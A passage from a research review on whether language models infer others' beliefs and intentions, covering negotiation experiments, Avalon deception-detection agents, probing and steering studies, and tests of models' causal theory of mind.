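A model whose interests match a negotiator's can correctly identify the negotiator's top priority by naming its own, without any insight into the negotiator. Li and colleagues call this *projection*. It suggests that theory-of-mind tests will overstate a model's ability if the characters want what the model wants, and the researchers recommend reporting results separately for shared and opposed preferences.

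The reader scored almost 13 points higher than the ordinary outsider's 53.8 per cent when interests matched, but only about 2 points lower when they were opposed. This may be because the two negotiators in a scenario never had the same top priority. The ordinary outsider presumably had the other negotiator's table, so projecting from it would already have given the wrong answer.

As with the two café observers, some projection can be reasonable when, for example, a transcript is unclear. But two sides negotiating a job offer have little reason to expect each other to share their priorities, and the reader also had the negotiator's offers as evidence.

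Tone had a smaller effect. Another model rewrote the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer style while the offers stayed the same. The firmer version led to slightly more correct answers, perhaps because a firm statement makes a priority easier to notice.

Calling the negotiator senior or junior did not change how often the reader found the top priority, but the reader's estimate of the worst deal the negotiator would accept was 1.1 points higher for a senior negotiator. The average error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of these estimates must already have been too high. The true value was always 30 per cent of the maximum, and the estimates in the basic version were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100, evidently because most were much too high.

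### Shared words and hidden preferences

In the last version, Li and colleagues asked the reader what the other negotiator believed the reader's top priority was. They compared this answer with the one the reader had given when it took the other negotiator's place. The two answers matched 72.5 per cent of the time, although the belief was right only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation far better than they infer what the other negotiator is thinking.

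The comparison is less striking because the same model supplied both answers. To predict the other side's belief, it had to predict how a copy of itself would interpret a transcript they both had. It also had access to its own true priority, which was the correct prediction whenever the other side had inferred it correctly. Two different models might agree less often. Still, the result shows why agreement between two agents about what each of them wants is weak evidence that either is right, since both may have misinterpreted the conversation in the same way.

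Because the transcripts stayed the same, the 15-point difference in the earlier test must come from the reader's own points table. But that difference does not show how much of the reader's overall error came from poor inference. Li and colleagues knew the true preferences, but they did not calculate how well an ideal observer could have inferred them from each transcript. If a negotiator said little about its top priority, or misrepresented it, even an ideal observer might not have done much better than 51 per cent. A reader of a finished transcript also cannot ask questions or make an offer to see how the other side reacts, as a negotiator can.

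The experiment also does not establish that poor inference caused the poor deals. In the half of the negotiations where the reader's estimates were more accurate, the agents lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value, against 21.3 per cent in the other half. They found the best outcome on the shared issue in 26.7 per cent of deals in the more accurate half and 18.8 per cent in the other. These differences are in the expected direction, but some negotiations may have been clearer, which would have made them easier both to conduct and to interpret. A direct test would be to tell some agents their partner's priorities before they start and see whether they reach better deals.

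### Claims from people who stand to gain

Someone who knows that a source has a motive to mislead can take that motive into account. Psychologists call this ability *epistemic vigilance*, which *Under the Influence* (2026) describes as monitoring other people's reliability and motives. According to *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), a listener's view of a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives should determine how far the speaker's words change the listener's mind, so vigilance involves more than general suspicion.

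Suppose a shopper thinks a laptop is equally likely to be good or bad. An independent reviewer recommends 90 per cent of good laptops and 10 per cent of bad ones, so a recommendation raises the probability that the laptop is good to 0.90. A salesman on commission recommends 95 per cent of good laptops and 70 per cent of bad ones, so his recommendation raises it only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or 0.58. A warning from him is much more informative, because his commission gives him a reason to recommend even bad laptops. It lowers the probability to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14.

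Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models consider a speaker's motives when judging what they are told. They first used controlled experiments from cognitive science and compared the language models' answers with those of a rational model of learning from people who have their own motives. The language models discounted information from biased sources, much as people do.

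The researchers then used sponsored online adverts, which are closer to what an AI agent would meet on the web. The models' judgements followed the rational model much less closely for these adverts. According to AI Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the correlations were above 0.9 in the controlled tests but below 0.2 for sponsored content on YouTube.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to extra information in the adverts that distracted the models from who was speaking and why. When they prompted the models to pay attention to intentions and incentives, the answers came closer to the rational model's. The correlation was still low, at 0.31 according to AI Paper Notes, but the improvement suggests that the models could make some use of motives they otherwise overlooked.

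A fair standard is also harder to define for the adverts. In a controlled test, the experimenter can specify what a speaker gains from a lie, but for a real sponsored video, someone has to estimate how much the money influences what the presenter says. A language model that makes a different but reasonable estimate will appear to reason badly.

### Hidden roles in Avalon

*Avalon* is a party game in which some of the players have to lie. In the version that Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, used, there are four Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know who is who, whereas the Good players know only their own role. The game has up to five rounds:

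1. A player proposes a party of two to four people to go on a quest.
2. Everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it.
3. If the vote passes, the members of the party secretly choose success or failure. A single choice of failure is enough to make the quest fail.

Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failures. An Evil player can sabotage a quest, but may also let it succeed to avoid suspicion.

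Rahimirad and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a simpler case with five players, two of them Evil. An Evil player in a party makes the quest fail 70 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, Carol and Dave go on the second, and both fail. Each pair must include one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not work this out. The answer the researchers quote gives every player a probability of 0.5.

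If the second quest succeeds instead, how much we learn depends on how often Evil players hide. The table shows each player's probability of being Evil, summed over all ten possible pairs.

| Player | Both quests fail | Second succeeds, and Evil players always sabotage | Second succeeds, and Evil players sabotage 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice or Bob (each) | 50% | 67% | 64% |
| Carol or Dave (each) | 50% | 0% | 13% |
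| Eve | 0% | 67% | 44% |

A successful quest suggests that Carol and Dave are Good but doesn't prove it, because Evil players sometimes choose not to sabotage. An ideal observer therefore has to know what Evil players want and how they behave when they are trying not to be noticed.

### Splitting the work between a graph and a language model

The hybrid system that Rahimirad and colleagues built, GRAIL, divides this work between a language model and a *factor graph*, a network that links uncertain facts, here the players' roles, to the evidence and rules that bear on them. GRAIL plays only as Good and works as follows:

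1. A small neural network looks at who joined each party, how everyone voted and which quests succeeded, and estimates how likely each player is to be Evil. The researchers trained it on more than 100,000 recorded games, without the players' conversations.
2. The language model reads the conversation and decides whether GRAIL's suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The system turns this into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. The value of β starts near zero and increases over the game, so early remarks count for little. (This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.)
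3. The factor graph combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are Evil.
4. GRAIL proposes or approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The language model writes its messages to the other players.

The language model does less in GRAIL than in LAIP, where it estimated how likely each action was. In GRAIL it can only raise or lower a suspicion, because Rahimirad and colleagues expected its exact probabilities to be unreliable. Most of GRAIL's information about how Evil players act comes from the recorded games, whose players were also trying to hide their roles.

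The next table shows how often each Good team beat four kinds of Evil team, with 20 games per pairing. ReCon is an earlier prompting method for dealing with deception. ReCon and GRAIL both used GPT-4.1 as their language model.

| Good team | Random players | ReCon | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Wins in 80 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 57 |
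| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 34 |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 30 |

GRAIL won only three more games than the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, so the results do not show that it plays better, though it produced less than a tenth as much text. Its advantage over ReCon is clearer, since it won almost twice as many games with the same language model. But GRAIL also drew on thousands of recorded games, so some of this advantage may come from data on how Avalon players behave rather than from exact calculation.

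To win, a Good player must also persuade others to reject a bad party, not just identify the Evil players. In the mixed teams that Rahimirad and colleagues tried, the win rate with a single GRAIL agent among three ReCon agents was 23 per cent, little more than the 20 per cent with no GRAIL agents. It rose to 43 per cent with two GRAIL agents and 65 per cent with three.

Votes are a better measure of inference, because a Good player should approve a party only if it seems to contain no Evil members. GRAIL also did best on this measure, and its advantage was clearest after the third round. ReCon and o4-mini became less accurate in the fifth round, when they had the longest record to consider.

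In a controlled study of Avalon with human players, most of them inexperienced, GRAIL won 67 per cent of its games. Participants rated its contributions above those of the reasoning models and often above those of other people. Rahimirad and colleagues believe it was the first language agent to beat people at Avalon under controlled conditions.

### Knowing the rules and reading the players

Saad and colleagues studied a simpler version of Avalon with three Good players and two Evil ones. They created 250 games in which software decided what happened and language models wrote most of what the players said. One Good player, the Investigator, had to identify both Evil players from the record and the discussion.

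If the Investigator goes on a two-person quest that fails, the rules imply that the other member must be Evil. This happened in 85 games, and GPT-5.4, which wrote the Investigator's reasoning without knowing the roles, gave the right final answer in 84 of them. In the other 165 games, the rules did not identify an Evil player so directly, but its final answer was still right 90.3 per cent of the time.

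These figures make performance look somewhat better than it was. GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of the reasoning each time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them. Claude knew the roles and broke ties in favour of the version closer to the truth. Knowing the roles probably made little difference to its choices, though, because two people who did not know them chose the same version in almost every tie they checked.

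The quest results alone were enough to identify both Evil players in only 12 of the 250 games, and Saad and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence came from the dialogue. This may overstate the dialogue's contribution, because the software also made Evil leaders and voters behave differently from Good ones. Quest results can also make some pairs of players much more likely to be Evil than others, even when they aren't enough to identify both Evil players.

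The researchers tested several recent models on 25 held-out games. Claude Opus 5.5 named exactly the two Evil players in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Guessing would do this in about four games. The models therefore recognised much of the deception, though 25 games are too few to rank them reliably.

Saad and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on the other 225 games. The best trained version matched Claude's 18, while the untrained model got 12 with the same kind of prompt. On 20 games that people had played, the trained version named both Evil players in 7 and the untrained one in 4. These games had an extra player and special roles, so they would have been harder even if the people were no better at lying. But the language models that wrote the artificial dialogue had to follow set tactics, some of which only Evil players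 used. A model trained on those games may have learned to recognise the tactics rather than work out why a particular player would lie.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) raises a related problem with games with only two sides. Every clue points towards one hidden side, so a model that knows how guilty people tend to talk can score well without considering what anyone wants. Mittal adds a third role, the Jester, to Werewolf. In games of this kind, a jester typically wins by getting voted out, so suspicious behaviour may come from a careless werewolf or from a jester trying to look like one. To tell them apart, an observer has to consider what each would gain from looking guilty.

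## Do models form inferences that they fail to use?

A player who votes out the wrong person in Werewolf may have misjudged who was lying, or may have judged correctly and then voted badly, and the vote alone doesn't show which. A language model can fail at four points between the evidence and the action. Suppose the woman walks to café B on a day when café A may have been closed, and an AI assistant then has to buy a voucher for her favourite café.

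| Step | In the café example | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the evidence | The prompt describes the walk and how often A closes | Read the prompt |
| Representing a conclusion | The model's internal activations indicate that B is the likelier favourite | Train a probe |
| Stating it | The model answers "probably B" | Ask |
| Acting on it | The model buys a voucher for B | Watch what it does |

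Models can make a correct inference and then fail to use it. In Ackerman's container game, capable models could nearly always say what a teammate wrongly believed, but they often chose a move without taking that belief into account. Conversely, one of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained recommended flights well but gave almost useless ratings of the traveller's preferences.

### How a probe works

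As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, the internal activations or *hidden states*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. To build a probe for an opponent's card, researchers run the model on many games in which they know the card and record the activations just before the model acts. They choose the weights that make the probe's outputs best match the true answers, then test the probe on new games. If it does better than chance, the activations contain information about the card.

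Even if a probe can read an inference from a model's activations, the model may not have made that inference, because the activations also contain a record of the evidence. A powerful probe could count the opponent's moves and compute a conclusion that the model never reached. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and check whether an equally simple program does as well from the text alone. A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the information, since the model may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

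A model may reach a conclusion that has no effect on its behaviour. To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model acts differently. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs, which pushes it towards, say, "the opponent has a high card". If the model then bets more cautiously, the information was probably connected to its actions.

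### Beliefs in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes, stated beliefs and actions in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- Matrix games. Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 past rounds.
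- Poker. Three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet over up to three rounds. The highest card among those still in the game wins.
- The Chameleon. Four players see the same 16 words. Three of them know which one is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who sees a list of historical periods and hears "factory" and "steam" can guess "industrial revolution".

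| Game | What the model had to infer | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | How often the opponent plays each action | Probe |
| Matrix games | The equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone | Probe |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated belief |

The exception probably comes from the method. For the secret word, the researchers measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each word, instead of training a probe. The models could evidently state something that this cruder measure did not detect.

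The other four results support different conclusions. The opponent's strategy is little more than a count of past moves, and a simple predictor trained on the visible facts of the game did almost as well on it as the probe. The same predictor stayed near chance on the equilibrium, so the models must have worked out part of it themselves. But the equilibrium follows from the payoff table, so an observer can't learn anything about a particular opponent from it. In poker, a probe could learn from its training games how much these players bet with good cards. The models had no such training when they answered, so the probe may have made part of the inference itself.

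Combining inferences was harder. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt stated that the opponent was one of two types, one that played A 28 per cent of the time and one that played it 63 per cent of the time. Probes on the larger models identified the type in more than 75 per cent of games. When each type had different habits in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65 per cent. When the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model first had to work out how each would play, accuracy was no better and sometimes close to chance. A more flexible probe showed the same decline.

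The models also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. If the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63 ÷ 0.28 = 2.25. In the early rounds, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its starting value.

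### A good belief and a poor move

For the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the payoff a player would get by always choosing the best action given the belief that the probe decoded from the model. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama scored about 34, while a player using Llama's decoded belief would have scored about 97. Across the three models, using the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have produced better play than the models achieved.

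The 95 per cent figure counts every gain, however small. Failure to use an inference about the opponent also does not explain all of the shortfall. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of these games one action must be better whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A only 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs, since B is the right answer whatever the model believes about the opponent.

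Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was towards the letter rather than the first option.

Steering tested more directly whether beliefs affect actions. In the matrix games, steering a model towards a different belief about its opponent moved its play in the expected direction about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss had no more effect than chance. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, where the direction came from the same crude measure of the secret word. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more and reduced the preference for A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

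A model can also play well without the belief that a probe looks for. When the two types of opponent differed only in payoffs, the type was hardest to read from the activations, yet Llama chose the best action 94 per cent of the time and Qwen 86 per cent. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without inferring its type.

These models are fairly small by current standards, because probing requires access to a model's activations. For newer commercial models, Sobotka and colleagues could only compare stated beliefs with actions. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap nearly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

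### Predicting a bargaining partner

The researchers in the previous experiments looked for conclusions inside a model that was playing. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) looked inside small models that only read other agents' conversations. The agents either divided a sum of money or negotiated a price, and the main task was to predict whether an agent would accept the current offer.

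The researchers trained their predictor on games between 13 well-known language models. They tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition, all based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models but with different prompts and rules. For each new agent, the predictor could use up to 16 of that agent's earlier games. It also received the facts of the current game (such as the offer and the round), the dialogue, and the hidden states of a small language model that had read the same game.

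The measure of success was *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a random offer the agent accepted gets a higher score than a random offer it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 16 earlier games, adding the hidden states of the best small model raised AUC from 0.79 to 0.83 in bargaining and from 0.80 to 0.85 in negotiation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model that was given the same 16 games and predicted the decision directly, scored about 0.06 below the best version in each case.

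The next table compares the hidden states of one small model, Gemma 2 2B, with its direct answer, again using 16 earlier games. The researchers left out the separate record of the dialogue to simplify the comparison.

| What the predictor received | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's direct answer | 0.585 | 0.464 |
| Gemma's hidden states | 0.701 | 0.536 |
| Facts of the game | 0.756 | 0.827 |
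| Facts and direct answer | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Facts and hidden states | 0.793 | 0.838 |

The hidden states were more useful than the answer but less useful than the facts of the game. In negotiation, Gemma's hidden states alone were little better than guessing, and adding them to the facts gained only about one point.

The evidence does not clearly show that Gemma had inferred what the agent would do and failed to report it. Gemma was given text that stopped just before the agent's decision, and its "answer" was the probability it assigned to "accept" as the next word. The trained predictor also used the agent's earlier games, which were not in Gemma's input. The hidden states may contain useful cues, such as how firm a message sounds, that only the predictor combined into a forecast.

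The benefit also depended on the task. When the predictor estimated an agent's next offer for splitting $10,000, the hidden states cut its typical error from $552 to $473, or by 14 per cent. They did not clearly improve its predictions of the next price in a negotiation.

### What the sender wanted

Someone who shares a finished birdhouse may want congratulations or criticism. The intention behind sending a message is called *communicative intent*. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that a cooperative listener responds to what the speaker meant as well as to the words.

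In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether language models represent this intent and act on it. Each message opened with a clause showing that the sender either was proud of a finished object or wanted to hear about its flaws, and ended with the same sentences about the object. A probe read the activations after this shared ending, and the test messages used wordings that had not appeared in its training.

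The probe identified the intent perfectly at its best layer in all six models tested, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Yet Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish for recognition only 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Steering raised the figure to 98 per cent. Three human raters, who did not know which replies came from the steered model, saw a similar improvement on a smaller sample.

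This was not true of every model. Three of the six respected the wish in 57 to 65 per cent of cases, and the other three in 82 to 93 per cent. The intent affected even the weaker models' replies, since they gave feedback much more often when asked for criticism than when not. But the effect was often too weak to overcome their habit of offering advice.

In these messages the sender more or less states the intent, so a perfect score is little evidence of inference. Kwon also tested messages that only hinted at the intent, by saying that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or that it was going into a portfolio. On these messages the probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for counting words. Presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have detected warmth rather than intent. But a probe trained only on warm messages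 still identified the intent in neutral ones 63 to 83 per cent of the time, which suggests that it detected at least some of the intent.

Kwon's first steering direction, the average difference between the two kinds of message at the layer where the probe worked best, did not produce the intended behaviour, but a different direction at a later layer did. At full strength, the later direction could also suppress feedback that the sender had explicitly requested, so it did not simply make the model more responsive to what people want.

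### Separating a poor choice from missing information

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, proposed a way to measure how far an action falls short of an agent's beliefs. Suppose the assistant believes there is a 0.63 probability that café B is the woman's favourite, and this is correct given the evidence. A voucher is worth 1 to her if it is for her favourite café and 0 otherwise. The assistant buys her one for café A.

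Its expected loss is 0.63 relative to an assistant that knew her favourite. Missing information accounts for 0.37 of this, because even the best choice given its belief would fail that often. The other 0.26 is the difference between the best choice's probability of success (0.63) and that of the choice it made (0.37). Okcu and colleagues call this second part the *belief-action gap*. The split resembles the earlier one between the information limit and the inferential limit, but it applies to an action instead of an answer.

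The researchers studied the link between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b as the model moved through a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole maze, which contained no other agent, so the experiment did not involve interpreting anyone else's behaviour. The researchers compared the action the model chose immediately with the one it chose after reasoning in writing.

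| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, but the probes decoded those beliefs less accurately. The probes correctly identified the model's position in 35 per cent of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. The maze was in the prompt throughout, so the rise in "missing information" reflects what the probes could decode, not what the model had been shown.

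Measuring the gap requires knowing what the agent wants. Okcu and colleagues inferred this from its actions by inverse reinforcement learning, but the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards. Random guessing among the four directions would predict 25 per cent. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the agent's values. Three cases don't depend on this estimate, because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it anyway.

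When the researchers replaced the start of the model's written reasoning with text from another decision, the model's choice followed the new text. Editing the activations that the probes could read had much less effect on the choice.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models don't measure whether a model acts on its inferences. They distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Researchers usually assume that a person who can predict a partner's behaviour will also use the prediction.

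They tested both with Rock, Paper, Scissors. The opponent made the same move in all 100 rounds, so a player only had to notice this and choose the winning reply. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. *Regret* is how far a player's average score fell short of the best possible score. A player who chose at random would have a regret of about 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
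|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but played almost at random. The predictions and moves came from separate prompts, so the model did not have to consider the opponent's next move before choosing its own. The models tested date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but comparing a model's predictions with its moves remains a useful method.

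Neither ability proves that the observer understands the other agent. A player can predict "rock" by noticing that every earlier move was rock, without knowing why. Similarly, o3 persuaded many of Moore and colleagues' role-players while asking them almost nothing.

### Missing, unused or disconnected

A model that acts badly given the evidence may be unable to draw the right conclusion, may be able to draw it but not do so unless prompted, or may draw it and still choose the wrong action. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing what the model is asked or told before it acts. Asking for the conclusion first should help if the model can draw it but doesn't do so unprompted. If the model can't draw it, asking won't help, but supplying the conclusion should. If the model draws the conclusion but doesn't use it when choosing an action, neither will help much.

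Some failures seem to occur because the models cannot make the inference. In the harder matrix games, neither probes nor direct questions reliably identified the opponent's type, although a better probe might. Inability does not explain the Rock, Paper, Scissors results, because the models made accurate predictions when asked.

There is good evidence that models often have abilities they don't use. GPT-4.1 matched people's payoffs in the Inspection Game when it had to predict the opponent's choice before making its own. In the maze, gpt-oss's actions matched its decoded beliefs more closely when it wrote out its reasoning. In Kwon's experiment, an explicit instruction corrected the unwanted feedback about as well as steering did, although an instruction can give the model the conclusion as well as a reason to use it.

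Some models choose badly even when they are given the relevant conclusion, which suggests that they can fail to use what they infer. Gemma, for example, still recommended flights poorly when Qiu and colleagues told it the traveller's likely preferences. Adding decoded beliefs to the prompt did not reliably improve play in the strategic games either. But the more capable models in the container game improved greatly when they received a list of who knew what, so this problem does not affect every model or task.

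When a model's activations support better play than the model achieves, either of the last two explanations could be right. The model may have formed an inference without using it, or it may have held only the separate pieces of information, which the probe then combined. Steering helps to decide between these explanations when it works, but a failure is inconclusive because the researchers may have steered the wrong part of the model.

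## Do these results show social cognition in AI systems?

*Social cognition* is the set of mental processes an agent uses to understand and deal with others, including theory of mind. Researchers disagree about whether language models have social cognition. They disagree about both the evidence and what would count as evidence.

### Four standards

Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. He is standing next to a closed box that he believes holds only oranges, and he believes that a covered basket across the room holds apples. Before agreeing that an observer understands Jason, a researcher might require any of the following:

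- Correct answers. The observer predicts that Jason will walk to the basket.
- Robustness. The observer's answers stay correct when the names, wording or setting change.
- A coherent causal model. The observer has a single account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. It uses this account to predict the walk, and also to work back from the walk to what Jason wants.
- Useful behaviour. The observer acts on its understanding, for example by telling Jason that the box has apples in it too.

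An observer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Riemer and colleagues, for instance, distinguish literal theory of mind (correct predictions) from functional theory of mind (useful behaviour). Moore and colleagues object that classic tests are "spectatorial", because participants only predict what happens in situations they are not part of. In their view, human theory of mind also includes a causal model that explains behaviour and lets people plan how to change each other's minds.

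### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind requires a causal model. Like any theory, they argue, it is a set of principles that predicts and explains. It should therefore be *coherent* (combining costs, beliefs and desires systematically), *abstract* (working the same way in different situations) and *consistent* (making predictions and explanations that fit together). It does not have to resemble the human one.

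Jason's choice comes from the researchers' first task, ContainerWorld. The basket is about 50 steps away, each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability it gave to each. Since Jason cannot see inside, the actual contents should not affect his choice. The researchers then compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several simple programs. One program combined effort, beliefs and desires as people are thought to, and the others each left out part of this.

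GPT-4o agreed most closely with the full program, which is evidence of coherence. But the task is easy, because crossing the room to the basket makes sense in only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so an observer who always answers "box" is right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o agreed less with a program that always chose the box, though, so it must have predicted some of the walks to the basket.

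To test abstraction, the researchers recast the same choices in MovieWorld, a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes, another starts in 90, and each lasts two hours. Genres replace fruit and waiting replaces walking, so every case has an exact counterpart in ContainerWorld. GPT-4o again agreed most closely with the full program, but less closely than in ContainerWorld, and the next best match was a program that ignored beliefs.

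The researchers also had GPT-4o infer beliefs and desires from actions. The table shows how well its answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, given beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, given the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, given the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
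| Beliefs and desires together, given the action | 0.39 |

An observer with a single abstract model should score close to 1 in every row. GPT-4o did worst on desires, which an observer most needs to infer to learn about an agent's intentions and values.

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o's consistency in two ways. In the stricter test, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions to calculate what it should infer from each action, and compared this with what it did infer. In the more lenient one, they checked whether the beliefs and desires GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it had been explaining. An observer can pass even with an odd theory of how people behave. For example, an observer might conclude that a man who waits for what he thinks is a romance must like action films, which is consistent as long as the observer also predicts that a fan of action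 films would wait for a romance.

GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect scores the researchers required on both tests in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect agreement does not rule out a relation.

The study also reports no human scores, so it is unclear whether people would come close to a perfect score. An 85-minute wait is a greater sacrifice than a 50-step walk, so a sensible observer might not give identical probabilities in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues think this difference probably explains the weaker agreement in MovieWorld, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.18 by itself.

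### What GPT-4o can tell us about later models

The researchers ran these tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results show that a model can give human-like answers in one task and different answers in an equivalent one. A high score on a single task is therefore weak evidence that any language model, including later ones, has a causal model.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only one language model, so their results do not show that later models would fail the same tests. They expect other language models to do similarly, because these models struggle to recover causal relationships from statistical patterns. They accept that larger models might develop a theory of mind, but they also think models might keep getting better at social tasks without ever having one.

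Even for GPT-4o, the result may depend on how researchers ask the question. In the restaurant experiments by Gelpí and colleagues, GPT-4o inferred preferences far better when the researchers split the problem into steps than when they asked for the answer directly. Its inconsistency in ContainerWorld may also come from answering without intermediate steps. Models that reason at length before answering might work through such steps unprompted.

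### Anticipating an opponent

Some newer models do well against opponents that react to them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* compares 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of four models. GPT-5 roughly matched people in the Inspection Game and beat the human average at Rock, Paper, Scissors.

The opponents in that game were programs with three levels of sophistication. A level-0 opponent ignores how the other player thinks. A level-1 opponent predicts the other player's next move from earlier ones. A level-2 opponent assumes the other player is predicting its moves in the same way. A player does best by reasoning one level deeper than the opponent.

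GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. With each step up in the opponent's sophistication, people's average score per round fell by 0.03 and GPT-5's rose by 0.06, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The researchers also fitted a model of reasoning to the players' choices. According to this model, GPT-5 usually reasoned at the right depth against every opponent. People clearly did so only against the simplest one and showed no sign of adapting to the most sophisticated.

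These estimates are uncertain. The analysis left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which the fitted model found no dominant belief about the opponent, and players who seemed to adapt more often did not score reliably higher. The comparison with people also favoured GPT-5, which had the last ten rounds written out in its prompt and no time limit. People had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds.

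The game measures how well a player anticipates an opponent's choices, but not whether the player can work out what someone wants, because both sides simply want to win.

### Creating a belief by acting

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can change what others believe without talking to them. The study is a collaboration between the University of Cambridge, Google and Prolific, which recruits people for research.

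In this reversal of the Sally-Anne test, the model has to give a character a particular belief rather than predict where the character will look for an object. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move the machine. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some tasks combine two or three goals. There are 600 tasks, 120 in each of five places, including a hospital and a hotel.

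For each task, the researchers also wrote a conventional version with a finished story and questions about who believes what. The next table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. The percentages come from the paper's counts of passes and failures.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created the right beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
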